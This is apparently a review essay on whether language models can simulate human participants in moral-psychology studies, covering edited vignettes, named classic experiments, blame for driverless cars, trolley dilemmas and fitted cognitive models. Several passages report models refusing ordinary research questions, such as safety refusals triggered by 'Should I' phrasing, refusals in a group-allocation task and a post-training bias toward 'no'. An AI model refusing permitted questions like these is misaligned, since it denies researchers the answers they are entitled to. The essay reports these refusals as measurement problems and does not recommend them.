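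Another edit changes traps for stray cats into traps for rats. People's ratings rose from -2.78 to 1.24, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from -3.96 to -1.59. The model still rated the rat traps negatively, but this was its largest change on any of the 30 scenarios. The wording doesn't explain why trapping rats should be more acceptable, so readers have to rely on their own view of rats as pests. On these two scenarios, the model's rating changed more for the edit whose effect depends on an unstated attitude than for the one whose effect is clear from the wording, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. Two scenarios are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a failure on this test can occur without competing intuitions.

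Most of the edits work like the one about the prisoners. In the edited versions, someone shuts the lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, or shields their money from falling debris instead of their partner. Only a few resemble conflict items. In one, a person stays to help a colleague start a car and misses the start of their own wedding instead of a concert. People's average rating fell from 2.90 to 1.20, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 2.96 to 3.84. The model may have picked up the change and rated the larger sacrifice as more admirable, while people thought about who was waiting at the wedding. That would be a difference in how they weigh considerations, which is closer to what the claim describes, but this is a single scenario with no matched control.

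People disagreed more about the edited versions. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 2.23 points, up from 1.58, and was largest for the guilty prisoners, at 2.93. Some of this disagreement may reflect different views about punishment, or participants' own conflicted feelings, but some participants may also have misread the sentence, as the models seem to have.

Newer models would probably catch more of the changed words. Schröder and colleagues note that errors with negations and opposites have become less frequent as models have grown, and the models they tested are far behind the best available in late 2026. In their own data, however, GPT-4o-mini responded less to the edits than the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. A model that correctly registers that a trap is for rats rather than cats must also estimate how much people would object to it.

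Researchers can also do the opposite and reword a scenario without changing anything that matters morally. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applied nine kinds of rewording to a published scenario about insider trading. Llama 3.3 70B broke the rule against insider trading in 0% of trials under some variants of the company's name and in 88.7% under others. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke it in 27,000 trials. These three models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this scenario and refuse. Consistent answers alone are weak evidence of understanding, because a model that ignored the text entirely would also give them. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the beard scenario, for example, stayed the same when they should have changed.

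### Classic experiments with and without their names

A model can also recognize a whole experiment. Training text describes famous psychology studies and their results, so a model may be able to give the response expected of a participant even if the exact materials were not in that text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests for this with PsyAgentBench, a benchmark of 41,904 trials. Each experiment appears either with its name in the prompt or as a routine task, and either in its textbook form or with the same structure but invented content. The prompt also assigns the model an agreeable persona, a disagreeable one or none.

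The best-known of the experiments is Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Participants hear other people, who are secretly working with the experimenter, all give the same wrong answer about which of several lines matches a reference line. Participants then give their own answer, and about a third go along with the group. Bose ran this experiment on three models and the others only on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The table gives that model's results when it was not assigned a persona.

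| Effect and measure | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented content | Named, textbook | Named, invented content | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share following the group) | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% | about 37% |
| Anchoring (0 = ignores the suggested number, 1 = adopts it) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing (difference in choice of the sure option) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
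| Sunk cost (difference in choosing to continue) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

The model gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. When it did, it stated the correct line before choosing the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lengths. The name may have worked as an instruction to behave like a typical participant. In the named version with invented content, the model conformed 39% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. A researcher who used only that version could have reported a successful replication.

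The two Llama models' conformity rates stayed close to zero whether or not the prompt named the study. When the prompt named the study and also gave the model an agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook version but only 3.8% on the invented one, as would be expected if it were recalling the original experiment. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B went from 96.7% to 85.8%, so recall of the textbook materials can explain little of its behaviour. The comparison between models is less reliable because the invented task, matching strings of symbols, was harder for the Llama models than for gpt-oss-120B.

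Anchoring, the tendency for an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, showed a different pattern. Naming the experiment made little difference. When the question concerned a fact gpt-oss-120B had learned, the suggested number did not affect its estimate. When the question concerned an invented quantity, its estimate was roughly the suggested number. Bose points out that using the only number available may be reasonable. People fall between these extremes because they often have partial knowledge and still rely on the suggestion. Averaging the two versions that did not name the experiment would give 0.48, very close to the human 0.49, although the model's answers did not resemble people's in either version.

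In the framing experiment, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, and their preference depends on whether the wording describes gains or losses. The model showed this effect when Bose named the experiment, and the effect was larger on the invented scenario than on the textbook one. If the model were recalling the published percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook scenario. The model may instead have learned that wording should matter in a framing experiment and applied that rule to new content. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could also come from something unusual about the invented one.

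The model never showed a meaningful sunk cost effect, the tendency to persist with a failing project because of what one has already spent. The scenarios state that continuing has poor prospects and that abandoning the project would save money. People know this too, but past spending still influences them. Of the four effects in the table, this one fits the claim best, because the model followed the stated facts and showed no sign of being influenced by past spending. Conformity and framing also fit the claim when the experiments were unnamed, but the results with names show that a model can produce a human bias when told which experiment it is in.

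In Bose's fifth experiment, gpt-oss-120B was asked to divide points between members of its own group and members of another, but it often refused. Without a persona, it declined 23.8% of the time when the prompt named the study and used the textbook groups, compared with 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. When it did answer, it modestly favoured its own group, but the refusals make comparisons between conditions unreliable because nobody knows what the missing answers would have been.

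The personas also caused problems in other experiments. In a sixth experiment, on returning favours, the agreeable persona agreed to a costly request every time and the disagreeable one almost never, whether or not the other party had done it a favour first. The disagreeable persona also reversed the framing effect in the named textbook version, from 0.62 to -0.32. Each persona was a single sentence, and the agreeable one included the words "values group harmony highly", which comes close to dictating the answer in a conformity experiment. A researcher who adds such a description to make a simulated participant more realistic may end up measuring the effect of the description itself.

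Four of the five main results come from one model. Bose also did not test prompts that give an experiment the wrong name, which would show whether the model identifies the task or just follows the label. Even so, the results make it hard to treat a reproduced classic effect as evidence that a model will behave like people in an experiment with no famous name or published result.

### Blame for driverless cars

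Some intuitions do carry over to new text. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the tendency to judge a machine driver more harshly than a human one for the same accident, using responses collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. In the first study, GPT-4 assigned more blame to an automated system that caused a fatal crash than to a human driver who did, as 325 Chinese participants had in earlier research. GPT-3.5 showed no such difference.

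Because GPT-4 might have seen the earlier study, Chu and colleagues then wrote a new crash scenario. In one version, a driver working for a supermarket chain loses control and kills a pedestrian after swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane on a cold and windy day. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. They gave the scenario to 259 Chinese participants and ran 117 separate chats per version with each model, all in November 2023, so the models had no earlier human answers to this scenario to copy.

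People rated the machine's blame at 6.73 out of 10 and the human driver's at 5.24. GPT-4's ratings were 6.72 and 3.80, and GPT-3.5's were 6.38 and 5.35. Both models therefore matched the human pattern of blaming the machine more, even though the scenario was unfamiliar. The gap was about twice as large for GPT-4 as for people because GPT-4 rated the human driver's blame lower.

The text states who or what was driving, but not why that should affect the blame when the behaviour is the same. People supply that intuition themselves, and the models' answers reflected it too, which is evidence against the idea that models respond only to explicit features. The models may well have learned the intuition from what people write about driverless cars, but a simulated participant needs this ability to apply a learned attitude to a case it has not seen.

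The wording of the questions weakens the result somewhat. For the human-driven vehicle, the question was how much to blame the driver, but for the automated one it was how much to blame the driving system "and its manufacturer". Some of the additional blame may therefore be for the company, and a model could respond to the mention of the manufacturer without any intuition about machines.

Another study in the same paper supports this worry. It used four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, and its questions were about the driverless car alone. GPT-4 rated the car's action as more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's, as American participants had in earlier research. Those participants had also rated the car as more responsible and its action as more intentional, whereas GPT-4 rated the action as less intentional overall and the car as less responsible in two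 of the four accidents. A common explanation in the models' responses was that a car running on programmed algorithms has no intentions.

GPT-4 also differed from people in how much negative feeling it reported about the new crash. Participants gave almost the same ratings whether the driver was human (7.43) or a machine (7.38), while GPT-4 gave a higher rating for the machine (8.50) than for the human (8.11). The earlier Chinese participants had also reported more negative feeling about a machine-caused crash, so GPT-4's answers were closer to the published finding than to the answers of people who judged the same scenario. The difference is small and could have other causes, but it shows that using a new vignette does not rule out influence from older results on the same theme.

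The results from the crash study and the edited scenarios are compatible because they test different abilities. Editing a published sentence leaves familiar text that can lead a model to repeat the old verdict, while the new crash had no such close precedent. To separate recall from careless reading, researchers could write pairs of unpublished scenarios that differ by one decisive word and compare models' answers with their answers to similarly edited published ones. If the models missed the word only in the published scenarios, familiarity would be the likely cause. Testing competing intuitions would also require new scenarios in which the models notice every fact and must decide how much each one should count.

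## Experiments that set one moral consideration against another

Sauter and Schirmer provide the most direct evidence on how models weigh competing considerations. They added a stated benefit, vivid suffering or a close relationship to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule.

### Adding one consideration to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer took their dilemmas from MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of ambiguous scenarios built around ten moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not break the law". Each scenario offers two actions, and they kept only the scenarios where annotators had agreed that exactly one action breaks the rule. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

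GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each scenario, and Sauter and Schirmer reviewed them by hand. In the hostage scenario, one variant adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams on a recording, and a third makes the hostages "your family". The two possible actions stay the same in every variant of a scenario. The final set has 302 base scenarios, with 269 variants that state a benefit, 138 that describe suffering and 178 that involve a close relationship.

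Sauter and Schirmer measure the effect of each addition with the contextual preference shift:

shift = p(rule-breaking action, changed scenario) − p(rule-breaking action, base scenario)

Each probability p is the share of replies in which a model chooses the rule-breaking action, averaged over three ways of asking the question, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. If a model chose to kill the leader in 18 of its 60 replies to the base scenario and in 27 of 60 when the hostages were family, the shift would be 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. A positive shift means that the addition made the model choose the rule-breaking action more often.

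In the base scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often after each kind of addition, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, stated benefits had the largest effect, followed by suffering and then relationships.

For the human comparison, 132 people judged 20 scenarios drawn from four of the ten rules. Each person saw only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the versions. The proportion of people who chose the rule-breaking action takes the place of the model's probability. People's shifts ranked in the opposite order to the models'. The last column of the table gives the models' average shift for the same four rules, calculated from Sauter and Schirmer's figures for each rule.

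| Addition to the dilemma | Shift in people (95% interval) | Average shift in 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated benefit | 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.095 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.074 |
| Close relationship | 0.122 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.058 |

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models prioritize codified justifications over the implicit, emotional cues that drive human intuition. This is very close to the claim about explicit features and competing intuitions. Their best example is a group of scenarios with a direct command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these scenarios, all three kinds of addition shifted people's choices a lot but barely affected the models' choices. The models seem to have treated the order as decisive, while people weighed it against the lives at stake.

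Other scenarios fit less well. In one, the reader must decide whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Some GPT-4 and Claude models completely reversed their choice when the text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety", so they were sensitive to suffering in this case. On assisted death, people shifted when the text emphasised a patient's agony, but most models did not. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' lack of change to safety training on that topic.

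### How firm the human ordering is

The human intervals in the table overlap heavily, so the ordering could easily be due to chance. Sauter and Schirmer show that each addition shifted human judgement, but they do not report a test of whether relationships shifted it more than stated benefits did. Their regression allows a rough test, since the coefficients for these two additions differ by 0.24. The standard error of that difference should be about 0.13, because comparing two versions of a scenario is about as precise as comparing either with the base. That makes the difference about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dividing each average shift by its standard deviation across scenarios puts stated benefits slightly ahead, at 0.78, compared with 0.76 for relationships and 0.69 for suffering.

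The models' averages also fall inside the human intervals in all three rows, though only just for relationships. The contrast between people and models is somewhat better supported than the human ordering alone, because it combines two opposite differences. People shifted 0.039 more for relationships than for stated benefits, while the models shifted 0.037 less for relationships. But the human difference comes from 20 scenarios and a mostly young, European sample.

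The sizes of the shifts also depend on how strongly GPT-4o worded each addition, and there is no common scale for comparing the strength of "your family" with that of "further crimes by the gang". The stated benefit sometimes goes beyond what the base scenario implies, as the gang's future crimes do, while the relationship variants usually change only a word or two. A stronger description of the benefits might have ranked them first for people too, so the ranking within either group means little. It is more useful to compare how people and models responded to the same text.

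The people and the language models did not read quite the same instructions, however. The survey told people to go with their "gut feeling" and not to overthink, which Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge may have favoured emotional and relational considerations. If Greene's dual-process theory is right, people with time to deliberate should give more weight to stated benefits, and so answer more like the language models. But Rehren's pooled analysis found that encouraging or hampering slow thinking had no statistically significant effect on such judgements, so the instruction may have mattered little. Nobody has tested this by giving the same 20 scenarios to a second group of people told to think carefully.

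The models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Sauter and Schirmer repeated the test with it on for two of them. GPT-5.1's shift for stated benefits rose slightly, from 0.053 to 0.062, and its shift for relationships fell from 0.047 to 0.033. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, shifted less for all three additions, with the largest drop for stated benefits, from 0.175 to 0.116. Reasoning did not bring either model's response to relationships closer to that of people.

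Unlike the general pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to suffering and relationships than to stated benefits, which is evidence against the view that language models can only follow codified reasons. But its resemblance to people doesn't extend to individual scenarios. Across the 20 scenarios that people judged, the rank correlation between its shifts and theirs was 0.40 for stated benefits, 0.20 for suffering and only 0.09 for relationships. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been sensitive to relationships in general, but in different cases from people.

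### Agreement on the base scenario and on the shift

A model can agree with people about a dilemma and still respond differently when a new consideration is added. The size of the change in responses shows how much weight that consideration carries. Suppose that 55% of people would kill the gang's leader to save strangers and 75% would do so to save their family. A model that chooses to kill him 55% of the time in both cases matches people on the scenario with strangers but misses the effect of the relationship. A model that goes from 15% to 35% is far less willing than people to kill him in both cases, but it reproduces the human shift of 20 percentage points.

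Sauter and Schirmer measured the two kinds of agreement separately. For the base scenarios, they sorted each answer into one of three classes (mostly keeping the rule, mostly breaking it, or in between) and counted how often the model's answer and people's answer fell into the same class. For the shifts, they calculated a separate rank correlation for each kind of addition, comparing the human and model values across the 20 scenarios. OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the base scenarios but had some of the highest correlations on the shifts, at 0.52 for stated benefits and 0.61 for suffering. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 50% of the base scenarios, but its correlation for stated benefits was slightly negative.

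Sauter and Schirmer cite examples like these in describing the two kinds of agreement as largely detached, but their full results are more mixed. Across the 22 models, agreement with people on the base scenarios had a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of each model's three shift correlations. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with people most often on the base scenarios (65%), also had the second-highest average correlation on the shifts. Agreement on the base scenarios was therefore a fairly useful guide to which models would shift as people do, but it didn't guarantee this for any particular model, and even the better models shifted only loosely in line with people.

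That looseness is partly due to the survey's size. With about 33 people answering each version of each scenario, chance alone would give the measured shift for a single scenario a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. For stated benefits, the measured shifts had a standard deviation of only 0.11 across the 20 scenarios, so most of the variation between scenarios could be noise. Even a perfect simulation of human participants would correlate weakly with such data. With 20 scenarios, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only six of the 66 that Sauter and Schirmer report are that high. But 48 of the 66 are positive, so the models probably did pick up some of the real human pattern.

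People were also divided on more scenarios than the newer Claude and GPT models were, and this difference is clearer because it does not depend on small changes within single scenarios. On 60% of the base scenarios, between 30% and 70% of people chose the rule-breaking action. The newer models' probability of choosing it fell in that range on at most 20% of the scenarios. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, an added consideration tends either to leave the answer unchanged or to reverse it. A model that reverses its answer on one scenario in ten has the same average shift, 0.1, as a population in which one in ten people change their minds on each scenario, so comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

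### More inaction in some studies, more intervention in others

Sauter and Schirmer's models were cautious about breaking rules, but refusing to break a rule often also means refusing to act. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, separated the two. They asked models either to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on what to do, and compared the answers with those of 285 people from a representative US sample. The 22 cases consisted of 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

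In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that this held whether or not the action would break a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot be the whole explanation. People tend to judge harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, a tendency known as omission bias. The models showed the same bias, but too strongly. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people, which suggests that they gave self-interest too little weight.

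In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model might contradict itself by answering "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on the call rather than help.

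A researcher needs both wordings to measure omission bias properly. Suppose a model says "yes" to leaving the call 20% of the time and "yes" to staying on it 40% of the time. It appears to help in 20% of cases with the first wording and 60% with the second. The average, 40%, is the better estimate of its willingness to help, and the 40-point gap comes from its preference for saying "no". Using only the first wording would greatly overestimate the bias towards inaction. The models' omission bias remained when Cheung and colleagues accounted for this preference, and it appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and included 491 people.

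These results are good evidence that models diverge from people when moral considerations compete, but they also show that part of the divergence is unrelated to that competition. A bias toward answering "no" is a response to the form of the question, and it could distort answers about easy cases just as much. Cheung and colleagues trace both biases to post-training.

Trolley problems have produced the opposite result. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models chose to sacrifice some people to save others in 64% of replies, compared with an average of 52% for people. If GPT models simply had a stronger bias towards inaction than people, they should have intervened less often.

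The 12-point gap is less certain than Engel and colleagues' t-test suggests. They report an extremely significant result with 40,994 degrees of freedom, which is what comparing 20,498 GPT replies with the same number of human values would give. But their human data consist of a single percentage for each of the 41 dilemmas, and collecting more GPT replies adds no human data. Some of the percentages come from earlier experiments, and others from neal.fun, a website that offers "absurd trolley problems", whose visitors may not have answered seriously.

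Their comparison of individual dilemmas is more informative. The proportion of people who would intervene in a dilemma only weakly predicted how often the models would. In one dilemma, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the patient's organs to save five others. Most people reject this even if they would divert a trolley from five people towards one, which also sacrifices one person to save five. A simulated participant has to reproduce such differences between cases, and these models reproduced them poorly.

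Engel and colleagues also told the models which principle to apply. One instruction ruled out any trade-off between human lives, another was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to balance human dignity against the number of lives saved. The ban on trade-offs reduced interventions to 29% across the three models, but much of the clear compliance came from o3-mini, and the ban had essentially no effect on GPT-4. o3-mini followed the ban faithfully but did not balance the two concerns when told to, which fits the claim well. GPT-4's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the claim, because a model that follows explicit features should have followed an explicit instruction.

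The pattern also varies between developers. The version that Engel and colleagues published in 2026, whose abstract Roth (2026) reproduces in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, adds models from four other providers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo strongly tended to maximise the number of lives saved and responded little to the instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded to them most. These differences, together with Claude Sonnet 4.5's unusual profile in Sauter and Schirmer's data, make it unlikely that language models share one general way of weighing moral considerations.

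### Refusals and the form of the question

The conflicting results on inaction may be due as much to how researchers worded their questions and counted the answers as to the models' moral tendencies. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI’s Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated a study in which GPT-4o had rarely chosen to divert the trolley, which had looked like a commitment to the rule against killing. He found that the question "Should I…?" had triggered safety refusals because it sounded like a request for advice. When he asked "Is it morally permissible…?" instead, GPT-4o favoured diverting the trolley in 99% of its replies.

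Models are most likely to refuse when a case is painful or controversial, so refusals can affect conflict items far more than their controls. Researchers deal with them in different ways:

- Engel and colleagues counted an abstention as a decision not to intervene. This lowers the measured rate of intervention, so it cannot explain why their models intervened more than people.
- Sauter and Schirmer set the probability at 0.5 when a model gave no usable answer to any repetition of a question. If a model refused the base scenario and then always chose to break the rule in the changed one, the measured shift would be 0.5, although nobody knows what it would have chosen at first. For most of their models, fewer than 5% of answers were refused or invalid.
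- *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up prompt that asked the model to choose one of the options. This produces an answer, but it may differ from the one the model would have given without pressure.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices. They argue that earlier conclusions based on a single format do not hold. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over question forms and option orders, which protects their results against much of this problem. Engel and colleagues asked for a choice between intervening and not intervening in every dilemma, rewriting some to fit this form, so their results are more exposed to it.

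### Predicting loyalty and choosing fairness

Sauter and Schirmer compared people's choices with the models' own default preferences, rather than with the models' predictions of how a person would answer. This could explain much of the gap for relationships, because the models in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026) predicted that people would favour loyalty but chose fairness themselves. A model has no family, and its developers have trained it to be fair, so when asked to choose for "your family" it might answer according to what it ought to do. Sauter and Schirmer's models may have shifted little for relationships because they were asked for their own choices, even if they could have predicted the human shift accurately.

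The study of relational dilemmas had no human sample, so it cannot show whether the models' predictions were right. The models may have overestimated people's loyalty, just as GPT-4 overestimated the effects of experimental treatments. It is also unclear how far the models' stated reasons explain their answers. The prompt templates asked for a "yes" or "no" before the reasoning, so the reasoning may only justify an answer the model had already given.

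A researcher who wants a model to simulate a participant should ask it how a participant would answer the same question the human participants received. If people rated how wrong it was for the cashier to steal to pay for her brother's operation, the prompt should ask which rating a participant with a given background would choose. Asking only "How wrong is it?" may produce the model's own verdict. "Would people do it?" asks about behaviour rather than moral judgement, and many people would steal to save a brother and still call it wrong.

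Cheung and colleagues found amplified biases even though they had asked models to emulate people's decisions. The best approach is to run the same scenarios with several prompts, one asking for the model's own judgement and others asking for a participant's answer. If the model matches people only when asked to predict them, it can produce their answers but gives different ones as its own judgement, and a better prompt could close the gap. If it fails with both kinds of prompt, it may be unable to predict how people weigh the considerations.

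### The studies closest to the claim

No published experiment appears to test the claim exactly as stated here. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) comes close. It uses 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with many people's verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and compares the distribution of those verdicts with a model's. Models reproduced human judgements when people largely agreed, but the match became much worse as people disagreed more.

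The narrow spread of models' answers would produce much the same pattern, so this is weaker support than it seems. If a model always finds an act acceptable and 95% of people agree, its distribution of answers is off by five percentage points. If only 55% of people agree, it is off by 45 points, even though the model still gives the majority answer. This could happen even if the model weighed every consideration as a typical person does. Cummins and Cummins also showed that people can disagree about a case without any of them feeling much conflict. Whatever its cause, the finding matters to anyone who wants to simulate a population.

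Earlier work by Nie, Zhang and colleagues addresses the claim's point about weighing more directly. In 2023 they collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled each story with the factors the original researchers had studied, such as whether a harm was avoidable. Newer models agreed better with people overall but still weighted the individual factors differently from people. Sauter and Schirmer's data also fit this pattern, since their models could agree with people about a base scenario but respond differently to what came next.

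*Discerning What Matters* (2025) examined explicitness by comparing six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard vignettes, where nearly every detail is morally relevant, the models were generally better than the ordinary people at identifying and weighing the relevant features. Several models did worse than people on new scenarios that buried those features among irrelevant details. This suggests that models benefit when the relevant features have already been selected for them. The study assessed the quality of moral reasoning, though, and a model that reasons better than most people does not simulate them well.

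None of these experiments varies explicitness and conflict independently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* crosses two factors, but these are the severity of the crime and the closeness of the relationship, both stated openly. Sauter and Schirmer added only one consideration at a time, so, as they point out, they could not study how a duty to family interacts with a pressing benefit. In their data, explicitness also varies with the kind of consideration, because only the stated benefits come with a reason.

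The hostage scenario could be adapted to test the effects of explicitness and conflict separately. One version would say only that the hostages are your family, while another would add that you have a duty to protect them, making the reason for partiality as explicit as in the benefit variant. Both versions would also need a control in which paying a small, lawful fee frees the hostages, so that nobody has to die. If models show less partiality than people only when the duty is unstated and the leader must be killed, the claim is right about both explicitness and conflict. If stating the duty makes no difference, the models probably give family less weight than people do.

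## Models of human reasoning fitted to people and to language models

If language models give family less weight than people do, researchers can try to measure that weight as a number in a formula. Psychologists call a formula or program that states how people get from the facts of a case to a judgement a cognitive model. For example, Guzmán and colleagues' weighing formula for the war dilemma has one number for the weight on civilian lives. Researchers can fit the same formula to people and to a language model and compare the numbers, or test which of several rival formulas describes each group best.

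### Fitting and comparing formulas

In an invented example, two formulas predict ratings of how wrong it is for the cashier to steal. The first uses only the sum stolen. The second also subtracts points if she steals to pay for her brother's operation. The number of points is a free parameter, which the researcher sets to the value that brings the formula's predictions closest to the actual ratings. If the best value is 2 points for people and 0.5 for a language model, the operation counts a quarter as much in the model's ratings as in people's. A correlation between the two sets of ratings would not show how much each fact counts.

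Adding a free parameter to a formula never worsens its best fit to the data, so a fair comparison has to penalise extra parameters. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of free parameters and L is the probability that the fitted formula assigns to the observed answers. Lower values are better, so another parameter is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 1. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses this measure and a second one that accounts for the number of parameters differently. Researchers can also fit a formula to some of the cases and test it on the rest.

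Even the best-fitting formula may not describe how anyone reached their answers. For example, someone who multiplies 6 by 7 and someone who remembers the answer will both say 42. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examines this problem by generating answers with one of 20 neural networks and checking whether the usual comparison identifies that network. According to the paper, the best-fitting network isn't always the one that generated the answers.

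Fitted parameters can also mislead, because their values can depend on which version of a theory is fitted. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fitted two versions of prospect theory, a well-known account of how people choose between gambles, to the choices of 360 people. Both versions have a parameter for which 1 means neutrality towards risk and a value near 0 means strong aversion. The estimate for people was 0.04 in the first version and 0.87 in the second, although the two fitted about equally well. A researcher who used only the first would have concluded that people were far more averse to risk than the language models, but the second shows almost no difference.

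Adding data on how people think can change which formula is selected to model their choices. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, added transcripts of people thinking aloud to data on their risky choices. For 69.4% of participants, the resulting formula belonged to a different class from the one found using choices alone.

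A poor fit is often easier to interpret than a good one, since a formula that repeatedly fails to match the answers is unlikely to describe the process behind them. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that prospect theory could not reliably summarise the choices of two of the models it tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The risk attitudes fitted to those two models therefore mean very little.

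### Blame and credit for lifting a box

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) compared seven formulas for how people assign responsibility. Its scenarios describe a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. The force each contestant exerts is their strength, from 1 to 10, multiplied by their effort, the share of that strength they use. The lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved in 55 such scenarios. The human ratings came from an earlier study.

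Three of the seven formulas use only what a contestant actually contributed, measured as force, strength or effort. Three others use possible effort, meaning whether the contestant, the partner or either of them could have changed the result by trying harder or less hard. The seventh, the ensemble, averages the effort formula and the one that considers both contestants' possible effort. No formula has a free parameter, so none can fit better merely by being more flexible.

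In one scenario, the box weighs 5 and both contestants have a strength of 5. Contestant A gives 20% effort, which produces a force of 1, and contestant B gives 60%, which produces a force of 3. Their combined force of 4 is less than the box's weight, so they fail. The force formula subtracts each force from the maximum of 10, which gives 9 for A and 7 for B. The effort formula subtracts each effort from 1, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

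Possible effort assigns blame according to each contestant's chance of changing the result by trying harder. With B exerting a force of 3, A would have needed at least 40% effort. Counting in steps of one percentage point, 61 of the 80 levels above A's actual effort would have been enough, so A's chance is 61/80, or 0.76. B would have needed at least 80% effort, so B's chance is 21/40, or 0.53. Contestants also get less blame if their partner could easily have changed the result, so A's blame is the average of 0.76 and 1 − 0.53, which is 0.62. B's is the average of 0.53 and 1 − 0.76, which is 0.38. The table shows all these results on a scale of 0 to 10.

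| Formula | Blame for A | Blame for B |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 9 | 7 |
| Effort | 8 | 4 |
| Possible effort of both | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Ensemble | 7.1 | 3.9 |

Every formula in the table blames A more, so this scenario does little to distinguish the formulas. Scenarios in which the contestants match on effort or force distinguish them better. When effort was equal, people gave both contestants similar blame and credit, but the language models gave more credit to the stronger one and more blame to the weaker one. When force was equal, the models rated both contestants about the same, while people blamed the stronger contestant, who had tried less, and gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder.

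The ensemble described people best across all the scenarios, correlating with their ratings at 0.92 for blame and 0.90 for credit. Considering blame and credit together, force described all three language models best, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's credit ratings also correlated with people's at 0.90, and that figure alone would have made GPT-4 look like an excellent simulated participant. When asked to hand out bonuses in a second experiment, people followed effort almost perfectly, while the language models again followed force.

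These results don't fit the claim about explicit features very well, because the prompt gives each contestant's effort as plainly as their force. They better fit a simpler account, that language models tend to apply one rule to the stated facts where people combine several considerations. Force is an obvious basis for that rule because it decides whether the box moves. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people value effort partly because it signals a willingness to contribute. But a rule based on force describes some models only loosely. Force correlated with GPT-4o-mini's blame ratings at 0.35, and the possible effort of both contestants predicted GPT-4o's credit ratings better than force did (0.72 against 0.58).

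### Why the gap is larger for failures

In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues repeated the responsibility experiment with 10 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Models of all sizes agreed with people about credit for successes, but differed much more about blame for failures. Larger models came closer to people on blame, though force still best described most models' judgements. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out how a failure could have become a success than the reverse.

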